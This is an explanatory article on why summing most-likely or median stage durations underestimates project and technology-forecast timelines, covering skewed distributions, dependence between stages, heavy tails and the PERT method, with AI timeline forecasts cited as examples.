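# Right-skewed stage durations and the bias of adding point estimates in technology forecasts

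## Why do the most likely stage durations add up to too little time?

Planners often estimate a finishing date by dividing the work into stages, each of which must finish before the next can start, and adding up how long each stage should take. Builders and software companies schedule projects this way, and forecasters have used the same method to estimate when a technology, including advanced artificial intelligence, will arrive. If each figure is the most likely duration of its stage, the total will usually be too short, even when every figure is correct.

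Suppose a team must design a product, then build it, then test it. Each stage has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking five, independently of the others. The most likely duration of each stage is two months, so the team plans for six months in total. But the project takes six months only if all three stages take two months each, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. There is a 43% chance that exactly one stage takes five months (nine months in total), a 29% chance that exactly two do (twelve months), and a 6% chance that all three do (fifteen months). The most likely total is therefore nine months, 50% longer than the plan, even though the plan used the most likely duration for each stage.

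The "two months" in that plan is a point estimate, a single number given for an uncertain quantity. A distribution gives every value the quantity might take and the probability of each. Three numbers are commonly used to summarize a distribution. The mode is the most likely value. The median has half the probability on each side of it. The mean is the average weighted by probability, which the average duration would approach if the team could repeat the stage thousands of times. When a distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the three are equal, so it hardly matters which one a planner uses. But durations tend to be right-skewed, with a longer tail of high values than of low ones, and in the usual right-skewed shapes the mode is the smallest of the three and the mean is the largest.

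### Ten tasks of about fifteen hours

Magne Jørgensen, a researcher on software estimation at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, works through a more realistic case in *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*. He imagines ten similar programming tasks. A developer will most likely spend about 15 hours on each, can hardly spend less than 10, and occasionally needs 40 or 50. These figures are hours of effort, but they also work as durations if one developer does the tasks one after another.

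He represents each task by a gamma distribution, a standard family of right-skewed curves that a "shape" and a "scale" number determine. Here the shape is 2, the scale is 5 hours, and the whole curve starts at 10 hours instead of zero. The mode of such a curve is 10 + (2 − 1) × 5 = 15 hours and the mean is 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 hours. The median falls between them, at about 18.4 hours. (Jørgensen's text also gives the median as around 17, though the formula in his own footnote yields 18.4.)

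With a shape of 2, the chance that a task takes longer than *t* hours is (1 + *x*)e^(−*x*), where *x* = (*t* − 10)/5. At the mode of 15 hours, *x* is 1 and the chance is 2/e, or 74%, so roughly three tasks in four take longer than their most likely duration. Those tasks run over by 7.5 hours on average, while the rest finish about 2 hours early on average.

Adding ten such tasks gives the following, on the assumption that they vary independently.

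| Number written down for each task | Hours per task | Sum for ten tasks | Chance that the real total is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 15 | 150 | over 99% |
| Median | 18.4 | 184 | about 75% |
| Mean | 20 | 200 | about 47% |

The sum of the modes is close to useless as a forecast of the total time. The sum of the medians is better, but the total still exceeds it three times in four, even though each task has an even chance of finishing within its median. Tasks that run past their median do so by almost 7 hours on average, while those that finish under it save less than 4, so the total for ten tasks usually exceeds the sum of their medians.

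Means always add exactly, but modes and medians don't always. If the team could run the whole project thousands of times, the average total would equal the sum of the task averages, because both calculations count the same hours. This holds for any shape of distribution, whether or not the tasks are independent.

In this example, the modes of *n* tasks sum to 15*n* hours, while the average total is 20*n*, so each added task increases the shortfall by five hours. Splitting a project more finely and giving a best guess for each piece therefore does not remove the problem. The most likely total is 20*n* − 5 hours. For ten tasks that is 195 hours, close to the 200-hour sum of the means and far from the 150-hour sum of the modes.

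### Why a stage can overrun by more than it can finish early

Even a lucky team has to do the work, so in practice a stage's minimum duration is well above zero. In Jørgensen's example, the minimum is only 5 hours below the mode. There is no comparable limit on how long a stage can take. Uncertainty about pace also skews durations to the right. Suppose a stage would take ten months at the expected pace, and the team is equally likely to work at double or half that pace. The stage then takes either five months or twenty, for an average of twelve and a half.

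Delays can also cause further delays. A crew that cannot start its planned task does other work out of order, or splits a task into pieces and has to set up again for each one. Programmers waiting for a component write temporary code and later redo it. Grey (2010), in *Origins of schedule overrun*, tested whether this loss of productivity could produce the skewed schedules that experienced project teams expect. He simulated a construction project in which ten areas each pass through four kinds of work, from civil works to final checks. Each task most likely takes 10 units of time, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 15. Without any loss of productivity, the project's duration had very little skew. Grey then made tasks take longer the later they started, with no increase for starts up to 10% late and the maximum increase at 50% late. With a maximum increase of 20%, the project's duration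 was already visibly skewed to the right. With 50% the skew was marked, and with 100% the distribution appeared to have two peaks. The simulation does not represent a real project, so it shows that compounding delays can create a long tail, but not how often they do.

Grey's plain run could mislead a planner who judges a forecast by its shape. Adding up many independent stages makes the total nearly symmetric, even when each stage is strongly skewed. (The total can stay lopsided if stages slip together or have extremely thick tails.) The skew still moves the centre of the forecast later than the sum of the most likely stage durations, so a symmetric forecast doesn't show that skew can be ignored.

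The last reason is that people often don't pass on the time they save by finishing early. The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt observed that a late step passes its whole delay to the next one, whereas an advance "is usually wasted". *Some constraints on the theory of constraints*, a project-management paper that quotes him, explains that a worker who estimates five days and finishes in four will probably sit on the spare day, because handing the work over would encourage managers to cut the next estimate. *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling* makes the related complaint that people work towards the estimate and so make it come true. Project scholars call this the Parkinson effect, after the saying that work expands to fill the time available.

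Project records show signs of early finishes being reported as on time, which *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) calls "hidden earliness." The book shows a residential construction project in which a cluster of activities match their estimates exactly. *Empirical Perspective on Activity Durations for Project-Management Simulation Studies* (Colin and Vanhoucke, 2015) gives figures for a commercial complex that took 360 working days instead of the planned 291. Of its 71 activities, 35 were recorded as finishing exactly on time, 22 as late and 14 as early. Some of the exact matches may come from site managers rounding to whole days, but work of uncertain length would not naturally end on the planned day half the time.

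Holding finished work until its planned duration is up lengthens a project, and the delay grows with the time allowed for each task. In the ten-task example, suppose the developer never hands over a task early. If the plan allows 15 hours a task, the average total rises only from 200 hours to about 205, because tasks rarely finish much sooner than that. If the plan allows the mean of 20 hours a task, the average total rises to about 227. So a planner who correctly adds means can still underestimate the total if the people doing the work treat each mean as a target. The average total is the sum of the average times the stages actually occupy, including any time a finished job waits to be handed over.

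### The likeliest date, the even-odds date and the average date

Someone who asks "When will it be done?" may want the most likely date, the date by which the project has a 50% chance of being finished, or the average date over all the ways the project could go. For one of Jørgensen's ten tasks, the corresponding durations are 15, 18.4 and 20 hours, and for all ten together they are about 195, 198 and 200 hours.

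The most likely date, the even-odds date and the average suit different purposes. The most likely date is the best choice for someone who wins only by naming the right date, but it can still be improbable. For the ten-task total, the most likely ten-hour band, from 190 to 200 hours, has a probability of only about 18%. The even-odds date suits a fair bet on whether the work will finish before or after it. The average suits anyone who pays a team by the hour, because costs follow the average in the long run, and anyone who will add the estimate to other numbers. None of the three is a safe promise to a customer. To have a 90% chance of meeting the promised total, the developer would have to allow about 230 hours.

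Adding the mean durations of a project's stages gives the project's mean duration, but adding their most likely or median durations does not generally give the project's most likely or median duration. To find those, a forecaster has to work out the distribution of the total from the distributions of the stages. For ten independent and equal tasks, the total's mean, median and most likely durations are within five hours of each other, so the sum of the means is a fair approximation of all three. They can be far apart when one stage dominates or when two or three stages are uncertain.

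Readers can easily confuse a forecast's mode with its median, as many did with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known and detailed scenario of how AI that surpasses people might arrive. They took the title as the date the authors expected. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across the board), and that their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026, after news reports that these forecasts had moved later, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, or with the output of a new model run with median inputs.

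The difference is about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2028 when the scenario came out and December 2030 in January 2026. Under the group's convention of treating a bare year as its midpoint, a reader who started from 2027 would see a delay of about three and a half years, although the median moved by about two and a half. The group also distinguishes the median arrival date from the date its model gives when every input is set to its median, and notes that the two sometimes differ significantly. This is the same problem as in the ten-task example, in a more complex model.

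The forecasts have since moved the other way. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without it. They also put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, which is much less ambiguous than giving only a year.

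### What companies actually add

Some companies do make this mistake in practice. Jørgensen obtained paid estimates from 44 small and medium-sized software companies in Europe and Asia, along with descriptions of how they had reached them. Thirty-two of the companies added single estimates for the parts of the job. All 32 either left unclear what their numbers meant or used a kind of estimate, typically "most likely effort", that gives a wrong total when outcomes are skewed. Six gave three figures for each part, such as a best case, a most likely case and a worst case, but four of them added each column separately. Only the other two calculated a mean for each part, using the formula of PERT, a planning method from the 1950s, and added the means. Five other companies used formal models that estimate the whole job from the top down, so the problem hardly arose for them.

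The survey suggests that the mistake is common, but Jørgensen warns against drawing strong conclusions from one small survey of a few countries, and the sample came from an internet search for firms that do offshore work. Only three of the companies he examined added a margin to compensate for low totals. He considers a margin a poor fix anyway, because a planner who does not know how far the mode lies below the mean cannot tell how large the margin should be.

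The estimates in the sum may already be lower than modes. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen asked 423 developers from Romania, Ukraine and Poland to estimate four programming tasks and then choose the description closest to what they had meant. The largest group, 37%, meant the hours they would need if they met almost no problems or no major ones. Another 27% meant the most likely number of hours, 5% meant the median, and 9% gave a figure they were unlikely to exceed. The remaining 22% could not say exactly what they had meant or had meant something else. The mean was not among the choices. Answers varied almost as widely within single companies, including one with 166 participants, so a manager who adds up colleagues' estimates is probably adding several different kinds of estimate. If trouble-free durations are the most common kind, the total will fall even further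 short than a sum of modes.

Experience does not seem to prevent errors in adding estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, found that professionals with a background in estimation gave totals inconsistent with their own estimates for the individual tasks. They named the error the summation fallacy and traced it to a habit of treating uncertain quantities like ordinary numbers. This habit can make a total too low or too high. A planner who adds up cautious upper limits, for instance, will get a figure that is much too high.

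## How large is the shortfall, and what does it depend on?

In the ten-task example, the sum of the most likely durations was a quarter less than the average total. In other projects, the gap can be negligible or several times larger. Its size depends on how skewed each stage's duration is, how many stages there are, whether they tend to run late together, and how thick the tails of their distributions are.

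### Why means add and medians do not

If stages follow one another and each has a finite mean, the mean of their total duration is the sum of their means, as in the ten-task example. Writing E[*X*] for the mean of a duration *X*, E[*X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ] = E[*X*₁] + … + E[*X*ₙ]. This holds even if a delay in one stage makes a delay in the next more likely. Parallel paths that must all finish cause an extra delay.

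Unlike means, modes and medians do not generally add. *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* (Imamura and Kato, 2025) gives a counterexample for medians using two independent risks that either happen or don't. Suppose each of two independent stages has a 40% chance of slipping by a month. The median delay of each stage is zero, because each will probably be on time. But the chance that both are on time is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the median delay for the pair is one month.

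One skewed item can account for almost all of the error. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), works through an example with costs, to which the same arithmetic applies. A programme buys 32 unmanned aircraft, and analysts give a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost for each of seven parts of the work. The most likely costs add up to $2.47 billion. In GAO's simulation, the programme had only about a 15% chance of costing that much or less, and the median cost was $2.61 billion.

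If each range is a triangular distribution, the usual choice in such simulations, its mean is the sum of its lowest, most likely and highest figures divided by three. Adding those means gives $2.63 billion. Software accounts for nearly 90% of the gap between that and the $2.47 billion, because its cost per aircraft could be anywhere from $3.2 million below its most likely figure to $17 million above it. The ranges for the other six parts are much closer to symmetric.

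### Five lognormal stages

Forecasters often describe an uncertain duration with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the duration follows the normal bell curve. Such a stage is as likely to take more than three times its median as to take less than a third of it. Rook and Kerman (2015), in *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals*, note that this shape tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together. Its spread depends on sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, and the three summary numbers are related by two formulas:

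- mode = median × exp(−sigma²)
- mean = median × exp(sigma²/2)

If five stages each have a median of one year and a sigma of 1, each has a mode of 0.37 years and a mean of 1.65 years. The modes sum to 1.84 years, the medians to 5 and the means to 8.24, so the largest sum is about four and a half times the smallest.

The gap grows quickly with sigma, because both formulas use its square. The next table keeps five stages with medians of one year and changes only sigma. The 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of a single stage.

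| Sigma | 80% interval for one stage (years) | Sum of modes | Sum of medians | Sum of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 to 1.4 | 4.70 | 5 | 5.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 to 1.9 | 3.89 | 5 | 5.67 |
| 1 | 0.28 to 3.6 | 1.84 | 5 | 8.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 to 6.8 | 0.53 | 5 | 15.40 |

Adding medians underestimates the total duration only slightly when a planner knows each stage's duration to within about 40%, but the shortfall is much larger when a technology forecaster thinks a stage could take anywhere from two months to seven years.

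The mean total in the third row is 8.24 years, but a forecaster who wants the date with even odds of completion needs the median of the total. That median must be simulated or approximated, because a sum of lognormals has no analytical distribution function (Huang 2026, *Comonotonic and moment matching approximations for sums of lognormal random variables*).

The oldest approximation in common use is the Fenton–Wilkinson method, which replaces the total with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). L.F. Fenton published it in 1960, but R.I. Wilkinson had used it at Bell Labs in the 1930s. For the five stages it works as follows.

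1. Add the means, which gives 8.24.
2. Add the variances, which is correct if the stages are independent. Each stage has a variance of (exp(sigma²) − 1) × exp(sigma²), or 4.67, so the total has 23.35.
3. Find the sigma of the lognormal with that mean and variance. Its square is ln(1 + variance/mean²), which here is ln(1 + 23.35/67.96), or 0.295.
4. Find its median, which is mean × exp(−0.295/2), or about 7.1.

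So the project's median duration is about 7.1 years, 42% longer than the five-year sum of the stage medians. By the same approximation, the project has about a 74% chance of taking longer than five years.

The method is more reliable in the middle of the distribution than at its ends. Rook and Kerman report that matching the mean and variance works well near the centre, and that Fenton matched higher moments, which depend more on extreme values, when he wanted tail probabilities. *Beyond Lognormal Sums* (2026) states that a mean and a variance cannot fully capture the skewness and tail of a sum, especially when its terms differ a lot or depend strongly on one another. In this example, the true total has a skewness (a measure of asymmetry, zero for a symmetric curve) of 2.8, while the fitted lognormal has a skewness of only 2.0. *Fitting the Log Skew Normal to the Sum of Independent Lognormals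 Distribution* (2015) found that the method fitted only part of the distribution for a sum of six lognormals with different spreads.

A lower bound on the median total needs no approximation. The ordinary average of five positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product. The geometric mean of the five stage durations has a median of exactly one year, so the median total is at least five years. The same inequality implies that the chance of finishing within 1.84 years, the sum of the modes, is at most about 1.3%.

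The error in adding medians also grows with the number of stages. With one stage there is no error. For independent stages with a sigma of 1, the Fenton–Wilkinson median is above the sum of the medians by about 21% for two stages, 42% for five and 58% for twenty. The excess cannot go beyond 65%, the gap between the mean and the median of a single stage. A forecaster who splits the path to a technology into many small steps and adds their medians therefore underestimates the total by more than one who uses two large steps, if every step has the same uncertainty relative to its length.

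### Five stages that could each finish at any moment

Some stages, such as waiting for an insight, have no minimum duration. If the chance that the insight comes in the next week stays the same however long the team has waited, the waiting time has an exponential distribution. With a mean of one year, the median wait is ln 2, or about 0.69 years, and the mode is zero, because the probability density is highest at the start.

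The total duration of five such stages in a row has a known, exact distribution. *Extensions of true skewness for unimodal distributions* (2022) notes that a sum of independent exponentials with the same mean follows a gamma distribution with a shape equal to the number of terms. Jørgensen used the same family for his programming tasks.

| | Sum over the five stages (years) | Actual value for the total (years) |
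|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0 | 4 |
| Median | 3.47 | 4.67 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 |

Adding the modes gives a total of zero years, while adding the medians gives about three and a half years. The project has a 73% chance of taking longer than that.

The mode, median and mean of the total are much closer together than those three sums. *Stochasticity in Feedback Loops; Great Expectations and Guaranteed Ruin* (2019), a control theory paper, uses a result from Hall's *On the Limiting Behaviour of the Mode and Median of a Sum* (1980) to show that the median of a long sum of independent terms ends up a fixed distance from its mean. That distance is the third central moment of one term divided by six times the term's variance. The third central moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive for a right-skewed stage.

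For exponential stages with a mean of one year, the distance between the total's mean and median is 2/6, or a third of a year, which already matches the table at five stages. For Jørgensen's tasks it is about 1.7 hours, so ten of them have a median of about 198 hours and a mean of 200. This distance does not grow as a project gets longer, but the sum of the medians falls another 0.31 years below the mean with every exponential stage. Twenty such stages have a mean of 20 years and a median of about 19.7, but their medians sum to only 13.9.

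### Stages that run late together

So far every stage has been independent of the others. The skewness of such a total is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of stages. Rook and Kerman give the rule of thumb that a sum of thirty or more independent and identical terms is close to a normal distribution. This is optimistic for very skewed stages. The total of thirty lognormal stages with a sigma of 1 still has a skewness of 1.1, which is higher than that of the five exponential stages.

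Real stages often share a team, a budget or a supplier, so whatever delays one can delay the rest. In the extreme case, called comonotonicity, a single random factor sets the duration of every stage, and if one stage lands at its 90th percentile, they all do. Percentiles then add exactly. As Hanbali, Linders and Dhaene (2025) explain in *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform*, the total rises whenever the shared factor worsens, so the 90th percentile of the factor produces the 90th percentile of the total. This holds for any number of stages and any percentile, including the 50th.

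If the five lognormal stages, each with a sigma of 1, are perfectly correlated, the sum of their medians is the correct median for the total, five years. The next table compares that case with independence and with a halfway case, in which the logarithms of any two stages have a correlation of 0.5. The first two rows use the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, and the last is exact.

| How the stages move | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | Mean (years) | 90th percentile (years) |
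|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3.5 | 7.1 | 8.24 | 14.3 |
| Partly together | 2.2 | 6.0 | 8.24 | 16.6 |
| In lockstep | 1.4 | 5.0 | 8.24 | 18.0 |

The mean is the same in every row. As the stage durations become more correlated, the median drops and the interval widens at both ends. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will give a median that is too late and an 80% interval that is far too narrow. Hanbali and colleagues, writing about insurance and finance, say that the joint behaviour of risks is hard to estimate and that people often assume independence to simplify the problem.

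The wider interval matters when delays cause losses. Huang restates a standard theorem that, for given stage distributions, the total is most spread out when the stages move in lockstep. Imamura and Kato explain that the mean stays the same, but the average overrun past any deadline, counting an on-time finish as zero, is at least as large as under any other pattern of dependence. With a deadline of 15 years, the five stages overrun by 1.8 years on average if they move in lockstep and by roughly 0.4 years if they are independent. However, Hanbali and colleagues point out that lockstep doesn't always give the worst value for a single percentile.

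Dependence also explains why adding the medians of right-skewed stages understates the total, while adding their cautious limits overstates it. A planner who adds stage percentiles is in effect assuming that the stages move in lockstep. Imamura and Kato prove that, for stages with finite means that do not move in lockstep, this sum is too low at some percentile. It must then be too high at others, because a mean is the average of all the percentiles and the stage means add up to the mean of the total. With jointly normal stages, the switch from too low to too high happens exactly at the median, so adding medians gives the correct median total. With right-skewed stages it happens at a higher percentile, roughly the 78th for the five independent lognormal stages and about the 69th for the five exponential stages.

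Stages can also compensate for each other, as when a long design phase makes construction quicker. Suppose two lognormal stages, each with a median of one year and a sigma of 1, move in exactly opposite directions, so that one takes four years when the other takes three months. The sum of their medians, two years, is then the shortest possible total, and the median total is about two and a half years.

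### Tails too thick for an average

Adding the mean durations of stages fails when any stage has no finite mean. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a stage takes longer than *x* times its minimum duration is 1/*x*^α. A smaller exponent α (alpha) gives a thicker tail, and the mean is infinite whenever α is 1 or less (Chen, Embrechts and Wang 2022, *An unexpected stochastic dominance*).

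With α = 1 and a minimum of one month, the stage has a 1 in 10 chance of lasting more than 10 months and a 1 in 100 chance of lasting more than 100. Each tenfold stretch of the tail is ten times less likely to be reached than the one before but ten times longer, so each adds about 2.3 months to the average. The tail has infinitely many such stretches, so the average is infinite.

Because no stage takes infinitely long, a forecaster may want to cap the tail at some large value. The mean then depends mostly on the cap. In this example, a cap of 100 months gives a mean of 5.6 months, a cap of 1,000 gives 7.9 and a cap of 10,000 gives 10.2. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, warn that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results. They also explain that past data may not settle the question, because any set of records has a finite average even if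 the underlying mean is infinite. In that case, the average keeps growing as more cases come in. Their real examples include cost overruns on information technology projects, whose tail can have an exponent of 1 or less.

Percentiles still exist, but Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved that adding them gives too low a total at every level when the stages are independent and follow the same infinite-mean Pareto distribution. For example, two such stages with α = 1 and a minimum of one month each have a median of two months and a 90th percentile of ten. Adding these gives 4 and 20 months, but the total has a median of about 5.1 months and a 90th percentile of about 22.7. The sum is too low even at the 99th percentile, whereas with finite means, as in the lognormal case, adding high percentiles gave too high a total.

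The result comes from research on banking and insurance losses, where it means that spreading a risk over several independent sources can make the total worse. In *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of spreading the same exposure and found that if one is more diversified in a precise mathematical sense, its total is larger. The result also holds for some positively dependent risks. For a project, this means that replacing one long stage with two independent stages of half the length gives a later finish at every percentile, if both halves keep the same infinite-mean shape.

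The effect of dependence also reverses when means are infinite. Chen and Wang cite work showing that for infinite-mean risks with a particular kind of positive dependence, stronger dependence makes the tail of the total smaller. In the two-stage example, the 90th percentile of the total would be exactly 20 if the two durations moved in lockstep, below the 22.7 for independent stages.

Monte Carlo simulation also can't estimate the mean total duration when that mean is infinite. The method draws every uncertain duration at random many times and averages the totals. If the mean is finite, this average converges as the number of runs grows, by the law of large numbers. Chen and Wang note that with an infinite mean, the average grows without limit instead. The share of runs that finish by a given date still converges, so a forecaster can estimate a median or a 90th percentile.

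A technology forecast can have an infinite mean even if no stage duration follows a Pareto distribution. If a forecaster gives a stage even a 1% chance of never finishing, its mean duration is infinite, though its median may be ordinary. The risk also grows with the number of stages. If a project has five independent stages that each have a 10% chance of never finishing, it has a 41% chance of never finishing, which the five medians don't show.

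### When the bias vanishes or reverses

If the stage durations are symmetric and independent, the total is symmetric around the sum of their centres, so adding the medians gives the median of the total. Adding the modes also gives the mode of the total if each stage has a single peak. Both results also hold for jointly normal stages, even when they are correlated. Lognormal stages with a sigma of 0.25 are close enough to symmetric that the sum of their medians is only about 3% below the mean total.

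Left-skewed stages reverse the bias. *Convex transform order of Beta distributions with some consequences* (2020) gives a condition under which a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities with a fixed minimum and maximum, has its mode below its median and its median below its mean. The mirror image of such a distribution has the opposite order. Suppose a stage cannot take more than 12 months, perhaps because its funding stops then, and teams usually use most of the time. A beta distribution with parameters 4 and 2, stretched over those 12 months, has a mode of 9 months, a median of 8.2 and a mean of 8. For five such stages, the modes sum to 45 months, the medians to 41 and the means to 40, so a planner who adds the most likely durations overestimates the total by five months on average.

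The bias can also disappear if the estimates are already padded. For a lognormal stage with a sigma of 1, the mean is at the 69th percentile, so a person who habitually gives a duration with a 69% chance of being enough is unknowingly giving the mean, and adding those estimates gives the correct mean total. To add up to the median total of the five independent stages, each estimate would need to be at about the 64th percentile.

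Larger margins make the total too high. If all five estimates are 90th percentiles, they add up to 18 years for work that takes 8.24 years on average. Each stage has a 10% chance of exceeding its estimate, but if the stages are independent, the whole project has only about a 4% chance of exceeding the total.

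## Does the PERT method correct it?

The Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT, corrects part of the bias. The planner gathers three estimates for each stage instead of one, turns them into an approximate mean, and adds the means. If the three estimates are realistic, most of the shortfall disappears. But estimators usually give ranges that are far too narrow, which makes PERT's total hardly better than a sum of most likely durations. PERT also has its own bias when several lines of work must all finish before the next step can start.

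### How the US Navy built it

In the late 1950s the US Navy's Special Projects Office was developing Polaris, a submarine-launched ballistic missile. On 27 January 1958 it began a project to improve how it planned and tracked the work, with a team from its own staff, the consultancy Booz, Allen & Hamilton and Lockheed's missile division. The U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) explains why. The office rated each subsystem as being in "good shape" or having a "minor weakness", so a small slip that would later delay something important could go unnoticed. The programme might have 5,000 events worth following, and nobody had charted which depended on which. Research work had few close precedents, so the team relied on the judgement of engineers, who said the only realistic way to estimate development work was to give a range.

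Malcolm, Roseboom, Clark and Fazar published the PERT method in 1959 in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*. A PERT forecast takes four steps.

1. An engineer who will do or supervise the work gives three durations for each activity, which is PERT's word for a stage. There should be practically no hope of beating the low one. The likely one is the mode. About one in a hundred similar activities should need the high one.
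2. The analyst calculates a mean, (low + 4 × likely + high)/6, and a standard deviation, (high − low)/6.
3. The analyst works forward through the network of activities. Where several of them lead to the same event, the one with the latest expected finish sets the date of that event. The chain that sets the final date is the critical path, and a delay anywhere on it delays the whole project.
4. The analyst adds the means and the variances along the critical path, treats the total as normally distributed, and reads off the chance of meeting any given deadline.

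In the Navy's worked example, the final event was expected in 92 weeks, with a variance of 38, or a standard deviation of about 6.2 weeks. The schedule called for week 82, which was 1.6 standard deviations earlier, so the chance of meeting it was about 5%.

Ballesteros-Pérez (2017) complains in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics* that many students and professionals think of PERT as a three-point formula or a way of drawing networks, and never learn the part that forecasts the whole project.

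### Adding means instead of modes

PERT estimates the mean of each stage and adds the means, which is the correct way to get the expected total. In Jørgensen's example, ten programming tasks most likely take 15 hours each but average 20. A well-informed developer would give 10 hours as the low figure, 15 as the most likely and about 43 as the high figure, exceeded one time in a hundred. The formula turns these into a mean of 18.9 hours per task, or 189 hours for all ten. The true average total is 200 hours and the sum of the modes is 150, so PERT removes more than three quarters of the shortfall.

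The next table repeats the exercise for two of the lognormal examples, both of which have five stages, each with a median of one year. The estimator again knows the distribution perfectly and gives its 1st percentile, mode and 99th percentile.

| Stages | Sum of modes | Sum of PERT means | True mean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten programming tasks (hours) | 150 | 189 | 200 |
| Five lognormal stages, sigma 0.5 (years) | 3.89 | 5.52 | 5.67 |
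| Five lognormal stages, sigma 1 (years) | 1.84 | 9.84 | 8.24 |

The PERT formula slightly underestimates durations for moderately skewed stages and overestimates them by 19% for the very skewed stages in the last row, because it gives the extreme value a weight of one sixth however extreme that value is.

PERT's standard deviation is less reliable. For one programming task, it is 5.5 hours, while the true figure is 7.1. Suppose the developer promises to finish ten tasks in about 211 hours, the total that has a 90% chance of being enough under PERT. The work would overrun about 29% of the time, even if all thirty estimates were accurate.

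### Does the beta distribution matter?

The two formulas come from the beta distribution, and critics attacked that choice first. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, identified three sources of error for a single activity: its duration may not follow a beta distribution, the formulas only approximate a beta distribution's mean and standard deviation, and the engineer's three estimates may be imprecise. According to Ballesteros-Pérez, the US Air Force had commissioned the work from the Rand Corporation because PERT's forecasts showed systematic errors.

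Accounts of the size of these errors differ somewhat. Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, report that MacCrimmon and Ryavec found errors of up to 33% in the mean and 17% in the standard deviation in extreme cases, but below 5% or 10% in realistic ones. Ballesteros-Pérez gives a likely error of 15% to 30% in both quantities, and says that much of it cancels out between activities. He also reports MacCrimmon and Ryavec's conclusion that triangular distributions would have given almost identical results, so arguing about the right curve was largely pointless. In his own illustration, the total duration of three consecutive activities is close to normally distributed whether each activity follows a uniform or a skewed beta distribution.

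The most thorough modern test, by Roos and den Hertog (2021) in *A distributionally robust analysis of the program evaluation and review technique*, supports this up to a point. They fixed each activity's minimum, maximum and mean, then calculated the longest expected project duration that any independent distributions with those values, not only beta distributions, could produce. On a standard library of test projects, with each activity ranging from 5% below its mean to 15% above it, this worst case exceeded PERT's figure by less than 1% on average and always by less than 3%, though some of their larger projects showed bigger gaps. When they widened the range to 15% below and 45% above, the gap grew roughly in proportion.

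Those ranges are narrow, however. An activity that stays between 95% and 115% of its mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 9% of that mean, and even the wider range allows only 26%. In Trietsch and Baker's field data, the standard deviation was never below about 37% of the mean, was typically about equal to it, and sometimes exceeded twice the mean. They calculate that the beta formulas approximate well only when the standard deviation is at most 66% of the mean, and 80% of their cases exceeded that limit.

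A second reason for caution is that Roos and den Hertog gave PERT the correct mean for each activity, whereas a real planner has to get the mean from the three estimates. *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions* compares PERT's curve with others that share its minimum, maximum and mode but may have different means, and reports significant errors. In an example from Smith (2026), *Approaches for Estimating Activity Durations & Probabilities*, an activity has a best case of 10 days, a most likely duration of 20 and a worst case of 70. The PERT formula gives a mean of about 27 days and a triangular distribution gives 33, though both are reasonable readings of the same estimates. The shape of the curve matters little once a planner has the right mean, but the three estimates do not determine that mean.

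Smith's example also shows that a normal curve fits a single skewed activity poorly. With PERT's standard deviation of 10 days, the curve gives a 2% chance of finishing within 7 days, although the best case was 10. It puts the worst case of 70 days more than four standard deviations above the mean, which makes it practically impossible.

A planner can estimate the mean more accurately by asking for different points on the distribution. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* recommends three-point rules from decision analysis that are several orders of magnitude more accurate than PERT's formula for beta distributions, and that use probabilities people can judge more reliably than a one-in-a-hundred extreme. One well-known rule, the extended Pearson–Tukey approximation, multiplies the median by 0.63 and the 5th and 95th percentiles by 0.185 each, and adds the results. For Jørgensen's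 task it gives 20.0 hours, which is the true mean. For a lognormal stage with a sigma of 1 it gives 1.62 years, against a true mean of 1.65 and PERT's 1.97. PERT's formula for the standard deviation is harder to correct. Ballesteros-Pérez recommends multiplying the result by a correction factor, but the factor never changes it by more than about 15%.

### Paths that run side by side

Some stages of a project run in parallel. A missile test, for example, cannot start until the motor, the guidance system and the launcher are all ready. A PERT analyst calculates the expected finish date of each parallel path and uses the latest one. On average, though, the last path finishes later than that date, because any of the paths might turn out to be the slowest. Schedulers call the difference merge bias.

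Suppose work needs two independent paths to finish, and their durations are normal with the same mean and standard deviation. The later finish equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The mean of that average is the date the planner expected, so the delay comes from the gap. The gap is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation √2 times that of one path, so its average size is √2 × √(2/π), or 1.13, standard deviations of one path. The work can therefore start, on average, half that amount, or 0.56 standard deviations, after the date the planner expected.

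| Parallel paths | Average delay beyond one path's mean (standard deviations) | Chance that all finish by that mean date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6% |
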